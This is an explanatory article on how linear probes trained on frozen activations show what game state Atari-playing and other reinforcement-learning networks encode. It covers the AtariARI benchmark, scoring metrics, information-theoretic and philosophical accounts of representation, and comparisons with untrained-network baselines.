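# What linear probe accuracy shows about the game state encoded by a reinforcement-learning agent

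## How a linear probe reads game state from a frozen network

A linear probe is a small classifier or regression model that a researcher trains on a neural network's internal activations to predict a fact the researcher already knows. For a network that plays a video game, the fact might be the position of the ball, the score or the number of the current room. If the probe predicts the fact well on new data, researchers commonly write that the network "encodes" it. That word covers several different claims, and the probe's performance supports some of them much better than others, depending largely on how the researcher trained and scored the probe.

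### The agent and its activations

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. The agent's policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. Many agents also compute a value estimate, a forecast of the total reward still to come.

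Much of the evidence on probing such agents comes from games for the Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, turned these games into a test bed by wrapping an emulator of the console in a standard interface. The agent observes the screen, which is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and picks one of up to 18 joystick actions. Its reward is usually the change in score since the last frame. The console's 128 bytes of working memory (RAM) hold nearly everything the game program has to keep from one frame to the next, such as the ball's position and the number of lives left. An agent that plays from the screen never receives those bytes, but a researcher can record them to get the ground-truth game state, independent of anything the network computes. Each component of that state, such as the ball's x position, is a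 state variable.

The agent is usually a neural network, which is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer below by a table of weights, then applies a simple nonlinear function, such as setting negative numbers to zero. The running example is the network in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (Anand, Racah and colleagues, 2019). In the version of the encoder described alongside the paper's code, four convolutional layers slide small filters across the picture and reduce the 33,600 pixels of a greyscale screen to 3,456 numbers. A last layer reduces those to 256 numbers, which make up the activation vector h for that screen.

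When Anand and colleagues use this encoder in a reinforcement-learning agent, they add two linear layers on top, one that turns h into the policy and one that turns h into the value estimate. The current screen can affect the agent's choice only through the 256 numbers in h, so h is a natural place to look for the game state. If the researcher holds the encoder's weights fixed, h becomes a frozen representation.

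### The probe

For a variable with a limited set of values, the probe is a linear classifier:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

The matrix W has one row for each possible value of the variable, and b holds one constant for each. Multiplying the network's activations by W and adding b gives one score per value. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe assigned to the true value, averaged over the training frames. For a single frame with the probabilities above, the loss is 0.41 if the first value is the true one and 2.41 if the third is.

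*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method in this form for image networks, and later work on game-playing agents generally cites it. Alain and Bengio attached a probe to every layer and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in the same object. They also noted that training a linear probe is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. The idea is slightly older than the term "probe". *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method in language research, traces it to two 2015 studies, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues, which trained classifiers on word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words) to predict grammatical and semantic properties.

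For a variable that is a quantity, such as a coordinate, many researchers use a regression instead. The prediction is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, w·h + b. Ridge regression chooses w and b to minimise

Σ (y − w·h − b)² + λ‖w‖²

where y is the true value, the sum runs over the training frames, and λ sets the price of large weights. The penalty matters more than it may look. A representation with hundreds of correlated activations allows solutions in which huge weights cancel one another on the training frames and fail to cancel anywhere else. *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence* (2026), a study of learned models of control tasks, reports that probes without a penalty did worse than a constant guess on some variables of a 768-number representation, which is why its protocol searches for a suitable λ on held-out data.

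Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, sets the penalty weight λ to 1 for probes on Breakout and Pong. The probed networks are world models, which learn to predict a game's next screens. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026), which studies robot-control models, first rescales the activations using training-set statistics, so that the penalty does not fall harder on an activation just because its values are small.

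A linear classifier can always reproduce a linear regression's estimate to the nearest whole number, but a regression cannot always match a classifier. Suppose a regression estimates a coordinate as x̂ = w·h + b. If the classifier's row for value k has weights 2kw and constant 2kb − k², its score for k is 2kx̂ − k². This equals x̂² − (x̂ − k)², so it is highest for the whole number nearest to x̂. But if a network laid out the positions of a ball evenly around a circle in activation space, a linear classifier could identify every position, while the best linear regression would explain only about 61 per cent of the variance.

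In both cases, the network's weights must stay fixed while the probe is trained. Networks normally learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from the loss through the layers to compute the gradient, or how a small change in each weight would alter the loss. The weights are then adjusted to reduce the loss. For a probe, the computation stops at h, and only the probe's own weights change. A researcher can therefore run the network over the recorded frames once, save the activations to a file and fit the probe to them. If gradients did reach the network, it would learn the game state from the labels, and the score would measure what the architecture can learn with supervision. Anand and colleagues also train this version, as an upper bound for comparison.

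A recent example is *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026), which freezes its representation networks and trains one linear predictor for the current configuration of the agent's body and another for the configuration one step later.

### The Atari Annotated RAM Interface

The Arcade Learning Environment gives access to the 128 bytes of memory but doesn't document what each byte stores. Anand and colleagues used commented disassemblies to identify and verify the bytes that hold important variables in 22 games. Enthusiasts had made these listings by converting a cartridge's machine code back into readable instructions and annotating them. The resulting Atari Annotated RAM Interface (AtariARI) returns a set of labels with every frame.

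Ms. Pac-Man has 17 labels. In the example that Anand and colleagues print with their code, the player is at x = 88, y = 98, one ghost is at height 50, and the other three are at height 80. The player has two lives and a facing direction of 3. Because that 3 is a code and has no meaning as a quantity, regression would be the wrong way to predict it.

The paper sorts the variables into five categories (its text announces six, but it defines and reports five):

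| Category | Variables | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Agent localization | 39 | coordinates of the figure or paddle under the agent's control |
| Small object localization | 27 | the ball in Pong, the torpedo in Seaquest |
| Other localization | 124 | ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man, ice floes in Frostbite |
| Score, clock, lives, display | 49 | the oxygen meter in Seaquest |
| Miscellaneous | 70 | the room number in Montezuma's Revenge, each block in Breakout |

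The published total is 308 variables, but the categories add up to 309 because the entries for Asteroids sum to 42 and the paper lists 41. The variables are spread very unevenly across games. Breakout has 31 miscellaneous variables, while Pong has six variables in all.

To build a data set, Anand and colleagues record play from eight separately started copies of a game. The player is either a program that presses buttons at random or an agent trained for 50 million steps with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm). The choice of player affects the scores because it changes which situations occur. The trained agent also takes a random action 20 per cent of the time, for variety. Each observation is a single greyscale screen at full size. A single screen can show where the ball is but does not directly show which way it is moving. Anand and colleagues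 warn users that the labels fit the original screen and that shrinking it makes the probe results inaccurate.

The next step removes variables that hardly vary, which are those with entropy below 0.6. Entropy is zero for a variable that never changes and grows as its values become more numerous and more evenly spread. The paper gives no unit for the threshold. A variable with two values would be removed once the more common value filled more than about 85 per cent of frames if the unit is bits, or about 71 per cent if it is nats. In either case, always guessing the most common value can still do quite well on some of the variables that remain.

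The researchers then train a separate probe for each variable on 35,000 frames. They use another 5,000 frames, the validation set, to decide when to lower the learning rate and when to stop training. They score the probe on 10,000 test frames and make sure that none duplicates a training frame. Scoring it on the validation frames instead would slightly inflate the result. *PRISM* (2026), which uses a nonlinear probe to predict actions in control tasks, acknowledges that it selects the training pass with the lowest validation error and reports the score from that same validation data.

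Every AtariARI probe is a 256-way classifier, since a byte can take 256 values. With 256 input activations, W has 256 × 256 = 65,536 weights and b adds 256 constants, for a total of 65,792 adjustable numbers per variable, or nearly two for every training frame. Many of them contribute little. For example, Pong's score runs from 0 to 21, so only 22 of the 256 outputs can ever be correct. A regression probe on the same h would have 257 adjustable numbers. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) fits ball and paddle positions from 3,136 encoder outputs, yet uses only 3,137 adjustable numbers for each position.

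Alain and Bengio warned early on that a probe with too many features can overfit, which makes its readings meaningless. Their remedies included using a random subset of the features or pooling each channel of an image layer into one number.

AtariARI's main purpose was to compare ways of training an encoder without rewards or labels. Anand and colleagues probed the features of PPO agents only in an appendix, and they call that analysis a first attempt. The same protocol applies to agents, but most of the benchmark's published scores are for encoders that were not used to choose actions.

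### Accuracy, F1, R² and recovery

Accuracy is the share of test frames on which the probe's most probable value is the true one. This is a harsh standard for a coordinate, because a guess one pixel off is counted as wrong, just like a guess on the other side of the screen.

F1 looks at one value at a time. Take "room 1" as the value. Let TP be the number of frames that the probe correctly assigns to room 1, FP the number it wrongly assigns there, and FN the number of room 1 frames it misses. Then

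F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "room 1" guesses that are right) and recall (the share of room 1 frames that the probe finds). A variable with many values has one F1 for each, and someone has to decide how to average them. The documentation of scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.f1_score*, a function in a widely used software library, offers a "macro" average, which counts all values equally, and a "weighted" one, which counts them by frequency. The choice can matter a lot. Suppose 85 of 100 frames show room 1, 15 show room 2, and a probe always answers room 1. Its accuracy is 0.85. Its F1 is 0.92 for room 1 and 0 for room 2, so the macro average is 0.46 and the weighted average is 0.78.

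Anand and colleagues also average a game's F1 scores across categories, so the single paddle variable in Breakout can count as much as all 31 miscellaneous variables together.

For regressions the usual score is R²:

R² = 1 − Σ (y − ŷ)² / Σ (y − ȳ)²

Here ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average of the true values. R² is 1 when every prediction is exact and 0 when the probe always predicts the average. It can be high even when few predictions are exact, as long as most are close. If a ball's position has a standard deviation of 40 pixels and the probe is typically off by 10, R² is 1 − 100/1,600, or about 0.94. The same predictions, rounded to whole pixels, would be exactly right only about 4 per cent of the time, assuming the errors follow a bell curve.

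Despite its name, R² can be negative on new data. It cannot be negative on the data used for fitting, because the regression could always have set its weights to zero and predicted the average. Raschka (2021), in *Regarding negative value of sklearn.metrics.r2_score and sklearn.metrics.explained_variance_score*, gives the typical cause as a model that overfits its training set and is then evaluated on a test set. Zhang finds values as low as −1.45 for ball position in the early layers of one world model, which means a squared error about two and a half times that of a constant guess. Such a value shows that this fitted probe failed, not that the layer holds a negative amount of information.

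Accuracy has no built-in zero of this kind, because the score for a constant guess differs from one variable to the next. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, supplies one. The games in that study are hidden automata, abstract machines with a few internal states. The agent sees a stream of symbols, chooses some of them itself, and earns a reward only if the machine finishes in an accepting state. A linear probe on the policy's features predicts the machine's current state, and Allchin reports the probe's recovery:

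recovery = (accuracy − majority) / (1 − majority)

"Majority" is the accuracy of always guessing the most frequent state. Recovery is 0 for a probe that only matches that guess, 1 for a perfect probe, and negative for a probe that does worse than the guess. It divides by the gap between majority and perfect accuracy because that gap varies by task. In one of Allchin's tasks, the machine tracks whether the number of ones so far is even, and the gap is about 0.46. In another, it tracks a binary number's remainder on division by three, and the gap is about 0.60. The same raw lead over the majority guess therefore gives a higher recovery in the even-or-odd task.

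If the most frequent value of a variable fills 85 per cent of the frames, a probe with an accuracy of 0.90 has a recovery of 0.05 / 0.15, or 0.33. It has closed a third of the gap between always guessing that value and reading the variable perfectly. A probe with an accuracy of 0.60 has a higher recovery, 0.56, on a variable whose most frequent value fills 10 per cent of the frames.

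## What it means to say that a representation encodes a variable

Even when a probe scores perfectly, researchers can mean different things by "encodes". Belinkov points out that papers on language models treat a good probe score as evidence of a representation's "quality", or of the "readability" or "extractability" of its information, often without defining these words. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes the strongest interpretation, that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict it.

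### Five claims about the ball in Pong

Someone who says that a Pong agent encodes the ball's height may be making any of these claims:

1. A linear probe can predict the ball's height from the activations, on the frames that the researcher collected.
2. The activations contain information about the ball's height.
3. Training made the ball's height available, or at least easier to read than it was before.
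4. The ball's height lies along one of the main directions in activation space, so that the activations shift steadily in that direction as the ball rises.
5. The agent uses the ball's height to choose its actions.

Each of these can be true while the next is false.

Suppose a skilled agent keeps its paddle level with the ball most of the time, and its network retains the paddle's height but discards the ball's. A probe can then predict the ball's height quite well on frames from this agent's games by reading the paddle's height. The activations do contain information about the ball on this data, because otherwise the probe could not beat a constant guess on new frames. But all of that information comes from the paddle's height, and it would disappear if the paddle moved at random. *Conditional probing* (2021) offers a way to exclude such indirect information by measuring what a representation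 adds to a baseline that the probe also receives. With the paddle's height as the baseline, these activations would add nothing to the prediction of the ball's height.

Information about the ball can also be present without training. A network with random weights preserves much of what is on the screen, for reasons given in the next part of this section.

Training might make the ball's height decodable without representing it along a single direction. A linear classifier would work on the circular layout described earlier, but no single direction in it would correspond to "higher". A similar problem arises in research on brain scans. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* reports a simulation that recovered the binary representation of numbers from their decimal features. The decoding worked because binary and decimal map onto each other systematically, even though their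 notation differs.

Finally, the ball's height could lie along a main direction that the agent ignores. In Anand and colleagues' agent, the two linear layers that read h compute only 19 weighted sums of h's 256 activations, even with all 18 joystick actions. So h can move along at least 237 independent directions without changing any of those sums. If some other training objective, such as predicting the next screen, had placed the ball's height along one of those directions, a probe would find it easily, but it would not affect how the agent plays.

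A later claim can hold without an earlier one. For example, an agent may use a variable that an early layer stores nonlinearly, as long as later layers can decode it. A linear probe on the early layer would then fail. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026), a study of probes used to detect test questions in a language model's training data, draws the usual conclusion that a poor score shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen point in the network.

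### What a network can do to information

The claim that activations contain information has an exact meaning. Let S be a state variable and h the activations. Their mutual information is

I(S; h) = H(S) − H(S | h)

H(S) is the entropy of S, or the uncertainty about it before anyone looks at the activations. H(S | h) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the Pong screen is divided into eight horizontal zones and the ball appears in each equally often, the uncertainty about its zone is 3 bits. If the activations always narrow the zone down to two equally likely candidates, 1 bit remains and the mutual information is 2 bits.

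Now let O be the screen and f the network, so that h = f(O). The data-processing inequality states that

I(S; f(O)) ≤ I(S; O)

The screen determines the activations, so the activations cannot contain more information about S than the screen does. They contain the same amount if the network never gives two different screens the same activations, because one could then, in principle, recover the screen from the activations.

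A single Pong screen shows where the ball is, so the right-hand side is already at its maximum (3 bits, in the example with zones). The network can only keep this information or lose some of it, and keeping it requires no training. A network with random weights keeps all the information about the ball's height as long as it never gives the same activations to two screens that show the ball at different heights.

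A network that compresses 33,600 pixels into 256 numbers need not lose much information, because 256 numbers of 32 bits each can hold 8,192 bits, and the console's entire working memory is 1,024 bits. The network can still lose some, for example when every unit that could have distinguished two screens outputs zero for both. How well a linear probe does on an untrained network has to be measured.

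*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) defines a probe's job as estimating the mutual information between a representation and a linguistic property, such as a word's part of speech. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss cannot be lower than the uncertainty about the property that remains once the activations are known, so the property's entropy minus that loss is a lower bound on the mutual information. On this definition, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound. The definition also implies no difference between a probe that finds the property in the representation and one that has learned the task for itself.

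Pimentel and colleagues then applied the inequality to BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence. If BERT never produces the same vector in two different contexts, the vectors determine the sentence, so they contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself. A perfect probe would therefore measure a fact about language and reveal nothing about BERT. Probes might still show how easy the information is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues urged the field to study this, but admitted that they had no definition of it.

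Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. They assumed that the fastText vector can be computed from the BERT vector, so fastText cannot contain more information. Yet in Turkish, their probes left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about a word's part of speech when given BERT vectors and only 0.23 bits when given fastText vectors. BERT did better in only five of the eleven languages, even though they trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. The reversal must therefore come from the probes and the limited training data rather than from the amount of information.

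Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, objected to the idea that finding a property and learning the task are the same thing. They split the probe's loss into parts:

loss = H(S) − I(S; h) + KL

The last term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the best the activations allow. In the example with eight zones, a loss of 1 bit could come from a perfect probe on activations that contain 2 bits, or from a probe that misses one bit when the activations contain all 3. The distinction between a rich representation and a capable probe is therefore real, but it weakens a single good result less than Zhu and Rudzicz suggest. The divergence is never negative, so a low expected loss always guarantees that the activations contain a good deal of information. The ambiguity is a problem in comparisons between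 layers or networks, where either term could cause the difference in loss.

### Information that a limited reader can use

Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace this with a reader who may use only a chosen family of predictors, V. Let H_V(S | h) be the lowest expected loss that any predictor in V can reach by reading h, and H_V(S) the lowest it can reach by ignoring h. Then

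I_V(h → S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S | h)

This quantity is called V-information. If V contains every possible function, it equals mutual information. If V contains only linear classifiers, it is the drop in cross-entropy from the best constant guess to the best linear probe. For linear regression with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, Xu and colleagues prove that it equals R² times the variance of S, so the R² of a linear probe is V-information as a fraction of its maximum for S.

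V-information is attractive mainly because it does not obey the data-processing inequality. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains all the information in the original text, since unlimited computation could decrypt it, but is almost useless to an ordinary reader. Decrypting the message adds a lot of usable information, even though it adds no information in the classical sense.

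A Pong network can similarly make a variable linearly readable when it is not linearly readable from the pixels. Take the variable "the paddle is level with the ball". The pixels determine its value, but a linear probe on them can only add a contribution from the ball's position to one from the paddle's position, so it cannot test whether the two heights match. If matches are equally common at every ball position and at every paddle position, the probe does no better than a constant guess. Now let b and p be the heights of the ball and the paddle, and let two units in the network compute max(0, b − p) and max(0, p − b). Both are zero when the heights match, and one is positive otherwise, so a linear probe on these two units can detect every match.

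A linear probe can read the ball's height directly from the pixels while the ball is between the paddles. It can weight each pixel by its row number and give zero weight to the paddles' columns and the score display. The weighted sum then changes by a fixed amount whenever the ball moves up or down by one row. If a probe on a trained network also finds the ball's height, training need not have contributed anything.

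Under V-information, saying that training made a variable available means that h has more usable information about the variable after training than before. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information. Usable information also depends on the choice of V, so one representation may have more of it than another for a linear probe but less for a small neural network.

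Restricting the reader to a limited family of functions also makes estimation easier. Mutual information is hard to estimate when the data have many dimensions, but for a bounded linear family, Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error of their measure shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of samples. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), by Pimentel and Ryan Cotterell, proposes a measure that accounts for how much data the reader has had to learn from. Like Xu and colleagues' measure, it is not bound by the data-processing inequality and captures one sense of how easy the information is to extract.

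### Velocity, memory and hidden state

A single screen shows the ball's position but not its direction. Suppose the ball is equally likely to be moving left or right, and nothing else on the screen indicates which. The direction is then 1 bit of information, all of which is in two successive screens and none of which is in the current screen alone. A network that receives only the current screen therefore cannot contain that information, however long it trains.

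Designers get around this by feeding the agent several recent frames at once, or by giving it a memory. A recurrent network keeps a vector m from one step to the next and updates it with each new observation. The data-processing inequality still applies, but the whole history now takes the place of the current screen:

I(s_t; m_t) ≤ I(s_t; o_1, a_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_t)

Here s_t is the state variable at step t, and the o's and a's are the observations and actions up to that step. The memory can contain more information about the ball's direction than the current screen does, but never more than the history does. If the game picked the direction of the next serve with a random number that didn't affect the screen beforehand, no agent could know that direction in advance. A probe that seemed to predict it would point to a fault in the data, such as test frames that overlap with training frames.

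Decoding direction from a recurrent agent with a probe supports a stronger conclusion than decoding position, because it shows that the agent's memory has retained information from earlier frames. Training may not be responsible, though, since a recurrent network with random weights also mixes old observations into its memory.

Accurate decoding of velocity by a linear probe does not show that the agent has computed velocity, even though the agent would have to compute it from the history to use it. Velocity is the difference between two positions, which is a weighted sum. If the agent's memory just stored the last two positions in linearly decodable form, a linear probe could do the subtraction.

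Some hidden variables are harder to read from a network that only stores its inputs. In Allchin's even-or-odd task, the state is whether the count of ones is even, which depends on the whole history, and the current symbol gives almost no information about it. If the symbols were fair coin flips, a memory missing just one of them would contain no information about the state. Even if the memory stored every symbol separately, a linear probe could not separate even counts from odd ones once there were two or more symbols, because no weighted sum of the symbols does so. For a long sequence, a linear probe can succeed only if the network has already done much of the counting.

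### When decodable information counts as a representation

Philosophers disagree about what a representation needs, if anything, beyond carrying information. A long tradition starts from the idea that representations carry information, as smoke carries information about fire and a thermometer about temperature. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that if representing something means carrying information about it, a successful probe is direct evidence of representation.

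*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records the objection that correlations are easy to find and do not guarantee that a system represents the fact in question. In a Pong agent whose paddle follows the ball, for example, the same activations correlate with both objects. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that a serious theory of representation must explain how a state can have one determinate content when it has statistical relations to many things. It tries to explain this by considering the parts of the system that use the representation.

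Neuroscientists debated this question earlier. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) criticise what they call the decoder's dictum, the principle that if information can be decoded from brain activity, this is strong evidence that the activity represents it. Defenders of the dictum argue that neurons plausibly combine their inputs roughly linearly, so a linear classifier can approximate the brain's own readout. Some go further and define a property as "explicitly represented" if it can be decoded from a linear combination of neural activities.

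Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy", meaning that they exploit any difference that separates the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. One study they cite decoded the direction of visual motion from brain scans with 86 per cent accuracy in V1, an early visual area, but only 65 per cent in V5/MT+, the area that specialises in motion. Decoding can also miss information that is present. In part of the macaque brain, single-neuron recordings show a strong code for face identity, but decoding from scans failed to find it.

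Only part of this problem carries over to artificial agents. A brain scan blurs together the activity of many neurons, so the classifier and the brain do not use the same signals. A researcher who probes a network has every activation that the next layer receives, which removes that source of error. However, the probe can still use information that the network does not. A linear probe on h shows that the policy layer could compute the ball's height in a single step if it had the probe's weights. But training fitted the probe's weights to the labels and the policy's weights to the reward, so the two may have little in common.

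Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns the philosophical demands into tests for language models. A pattern of activations represents a property, on this account, if it meets three conditions:

- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property, which a successful probe is enough to show.
- **Use.** The system uses that information to perform its task.
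- **Misrepresentation.** The activations can, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

A researcher can test whether a system uses a property by changing its activations so that probes for that property become less certain, while probes for other properties give nearly the same answers as before. If the system uses the property, its output should then show the errors expected from losing that information. For example, a language model that no longer has the information that a subject is singular should sometimes write "are" instead of "is". A switch from "is" to "was" would suggest that the researcher had damaged something else. Similarly, if a Pong agent uses the ball's height, removing that information should make it put its paddle in the wrong places without making it lose track of the paddle itself.

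To test for misrepresentation, the researcher takes a case where the agent misses a ball, sets the ball's height in the activations to its true value, and checks whether the paddle now goes to the right place. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes conditions for ascribing beliefs to language models, including close counterparts to the information and use conditions, but treats a misrepresentation condition as redundant for its purposes.

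Harding treats probes as stand-ins for the part of the network that reads the activations, so a good probe should resemble that part. Only linear layers read h, so a linear probe is a natural choice there. A linear probe is harder to justify at an early layer, where several nonlinear steps lie between the activations and the action.

The most serious objection to the use condition is that it ties representation to a particular task. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) compares a representation to a map of Toronto. Having the map explains how someone gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and also how they could get between any other two points in the city. If they count as having a map only relative to one journey, most of that explanation is lost. Similarly, a Pong agent's activations might carry information about the height of the opponent's paddle that matters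 when the agent aims a shot but not when it defends. Tests of the same network would then find that it uses this information on attacking frames but not on defensive ones.

This is a good reason not to draw a general conclusion from one kind of frame, but it does not justify dropping the causal requirement, and Yetman keeps it. He replaces use in a single task with three conditions: the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the variable, and the activations play a causal part in that behaviour. He proposes that these conditions, together with the presence of information about the variable, are sufficient for representation, and takes no position on whether they are necessary.

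Harding acknowledges another difficulty with negative results. A network may have back-up mechanisms that compensate for a change to an early layer, so the agent can keep playing well even though it normally relies on the information the researcher removed.

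## Comparing the probe score with simpler baselines

Belinkov imagines a probing experiment that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The answer depends on what the score is compared with. To claim that training made the ball's height easier to read, a researcher needs the same probe's score on an untrained network. It also helps to know how well guessing would score and how much of the answer could already be read from the screen.

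### Four comparisons

| Comparison | Procedure | What its score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | Always guess the most frequent value in the training frames | How far the label frequencies go on their own |
| Observation baseline | Train the probe on the raw input | What is linearly readable before the network does anything |
| Untrained-network baseline | Train the probe on the same architecture with random weights | What the architecture provides without learning |
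| Supervised network | Train the encoder and the probe together on the labels | A practical ceiling for this architecture on this data |

For a regression probe, the equivalent of the majority baseline is to guess the average every time. This is the weakest baseline, because almost any features that depend on the screen will beat it.

Either the observation baseline or the untrained-network baseline can score higher. A random network may lose information when it compresses the screen, but its nonlinear units may also make some combination of inputs linearly readable that was not so in the raw screen. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026), a study of networks that learn arithmetic, uses both baselines. Some properties of the numbers were perfectly decodable from the raw digits and from a random encoder, so the trained encoder offered no improvement on them at any stage of training.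 The trained encoder differed from the baselines only on properties that combine several digit positions.

The supervised network's score is a ceiling in practice, but another method may exceed it if training on a limited number of labelled frames overfits or stops at a mediocre solution. In Bowling, one of the encoders that Anand and colleagues trained without labels has an F1 of 0.96, compared with 0.95 for their supervised network.

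A model trained on the true state can serve as a ceiling for one trained on images. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) trained three kinds of world model on simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. They trained each kind once on images and once on the simulator's true state, then decoded the state with a small nonlinear probe. They report the probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control with shuffled targets. For positions, the error was between 0 and 7 per cent in most conditions, with little difference between the two inputs. For velocities, it was between 3 and 22 per cent, and the models trained on images did much worse than those trained on states. The comparison therefore shows a specific difficulty in extracting velocity from images. It doesn't show how much training improved the decoding of positions,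 because the control with shuffled targets measures the error of guessing, not that of a probe on an untrained encoder.

### Scores on the Atari benchmark

Anand and colleagues report the majority baseline, the untrained network and the supervised network for all 22 games, alongside several encoders trained without labels. Every encoder has 256 outputs. These are the F1 scores on frames from random play:

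| Variables | Majority | Untrained | VAE | ST-DIM | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small objects | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Agent position | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Other positions | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Score, clock, lives, display | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Miscellaneous | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| **Mean over games** | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

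The variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress a screen into a short code and redraw the screen from it. ST-DIM, the paper's own method, is contrastive, which means that it learns by telling the right answer from wrong ones. Given the current screen, it has to pick out the true next screen from a batch of candidates, one small patch at a time. If h is the activation vector for the current screen and p the vector for a patch of a candidate, the candidate's score is s = hᵀWp, where W is a learned table of weights. The loss is

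−log( exp(s_true) / Σ exp(s_candidate) )

with the sum running over all the candidates, including the true one.

Training accounts for 0.24 of the 0.54 gap between ST-DIM's score of 0.68 and the majority baseline's 0.14. The untrained network, which scores 0.44, accounts for the other 0.30. The choice of metric matters a little. In accuracy, the majority baseline scores 0.24 and the untrained network 0.48, so the untrained network's lead over the baseline shrinks from 0.30 to 0.24.

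Training added the most on small objects, the category where ST-DIM scores lowest. ST-DIM reaches only 0.51 there, but the untrained network barely beats guessing, so the gain is 0.32. On the miscellaneous variables, ST-DIM scores 0.75, but training added only 0.16. Single games can differ even more. ST-DIM scores about the same in Pong (0.81) and Montezuma's Revenge (0.78), but the untrained network scores 0.17 in Pong and 0.68 in Montezuma's Revenge.

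Training can also make a variable harder for a probe to read. The VAE scores below the untrained network in nine of the 22 games, and in Freeway it drops from 0.50 to 0.01, no better than guessing. Anand and colleagues point out that a model that has to reproduce every pixel is penalised very little for getting a small object wrong. A variant of their own method that takes its wrong candidates from a different game has a mean F1 of 0.26, far below the untrained network, presumably because an encoder can solve that task by recognising the game and ignoring everything that changes during play. The paper's trained PPO agents also score below an untrained network.

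The information a contrastive encoder keeps depends on what helps it pick the right screen. Boxing displays a clock, and an encoder can use it to identify the next screen without encoding the boxers' positions. Contrastive predictive coding (CPC), an older method that scores 0.61 across all the games, has an F1 of 0.79 for the clock in Boxing and 0.19 for the player's x position. ST-DIM scores 0.92 for the clock and 0.56 for the x position, since the clock is little help in matching patches from the rest of the screen.

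Some of ST-DIM's lead over the other methods may come from encoding information in a form that a linear probe can read more easily, rather than from encoding more information. Its score s is linear in h, and Anand and colleagues argue that this pushes the encoder towards linearly predictable features.

Later encoders have raised the benchmark's best score. *State Representation Learning Using an Unbalanced Atlas* (Meng, Goodwin and colleagues, 2023) reports a mean F1 of 0.75 over 19 of the games, on which ST-DIM averages 0.72. *Maximum Manifold Capacity Representations in State Representation Learning* (Meng, Goodwin and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.78. Both methods train with 16,384 output units instead of 256. Widening ST-DIM to the same size lowered its mean to 0.70, but all of the drop comes from Freeway, where the wide version averaged 0.30 over five runs with a standard deviation of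 0.355. Over the other 18 games, the wide version scores slightly higher, at 0.72 against 0.71. The main results tables of both papers leave out the untrained network. With 256 outputs, it averages 0.45 on these 19 games, and a wider one might do better, so it is hard to say how much of the 0.78 comes from training.

The original benchmark also lacks an observation baseline, and adding one would be awkward. A 256-way linear classifier on 33,600 pixels has about 8.6 million weights, compared with 65,792 for a probe on 256 activations. With 35,000 training frames, the pixel classifier's score would depend heavily on how well the researcher controlled overfitting.

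### Why an untrained network scores so well

An untrained convolutional network has random filters, but each filter still responds to one small part of the screen at a time. If an object moves, the responses to it move as well. In the encoder that Anand and colleagues use, most of the 3,456 outputs of the convolutional layers depend on a limited region of the screen. The last layer combines these outputs into 256 activations using random weights. The pattern an object adds to the activations therefore depends on its position, and the probe learns from the labels which pattern goes with which position.

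This also explains the differences between categories. A given score always appears as the same digits in the same place, so it produces a consistent and fairly large change in the activations. A ball covers only a few pixels, so its pattern is faint, and everything else that moves on the screen adds variation.

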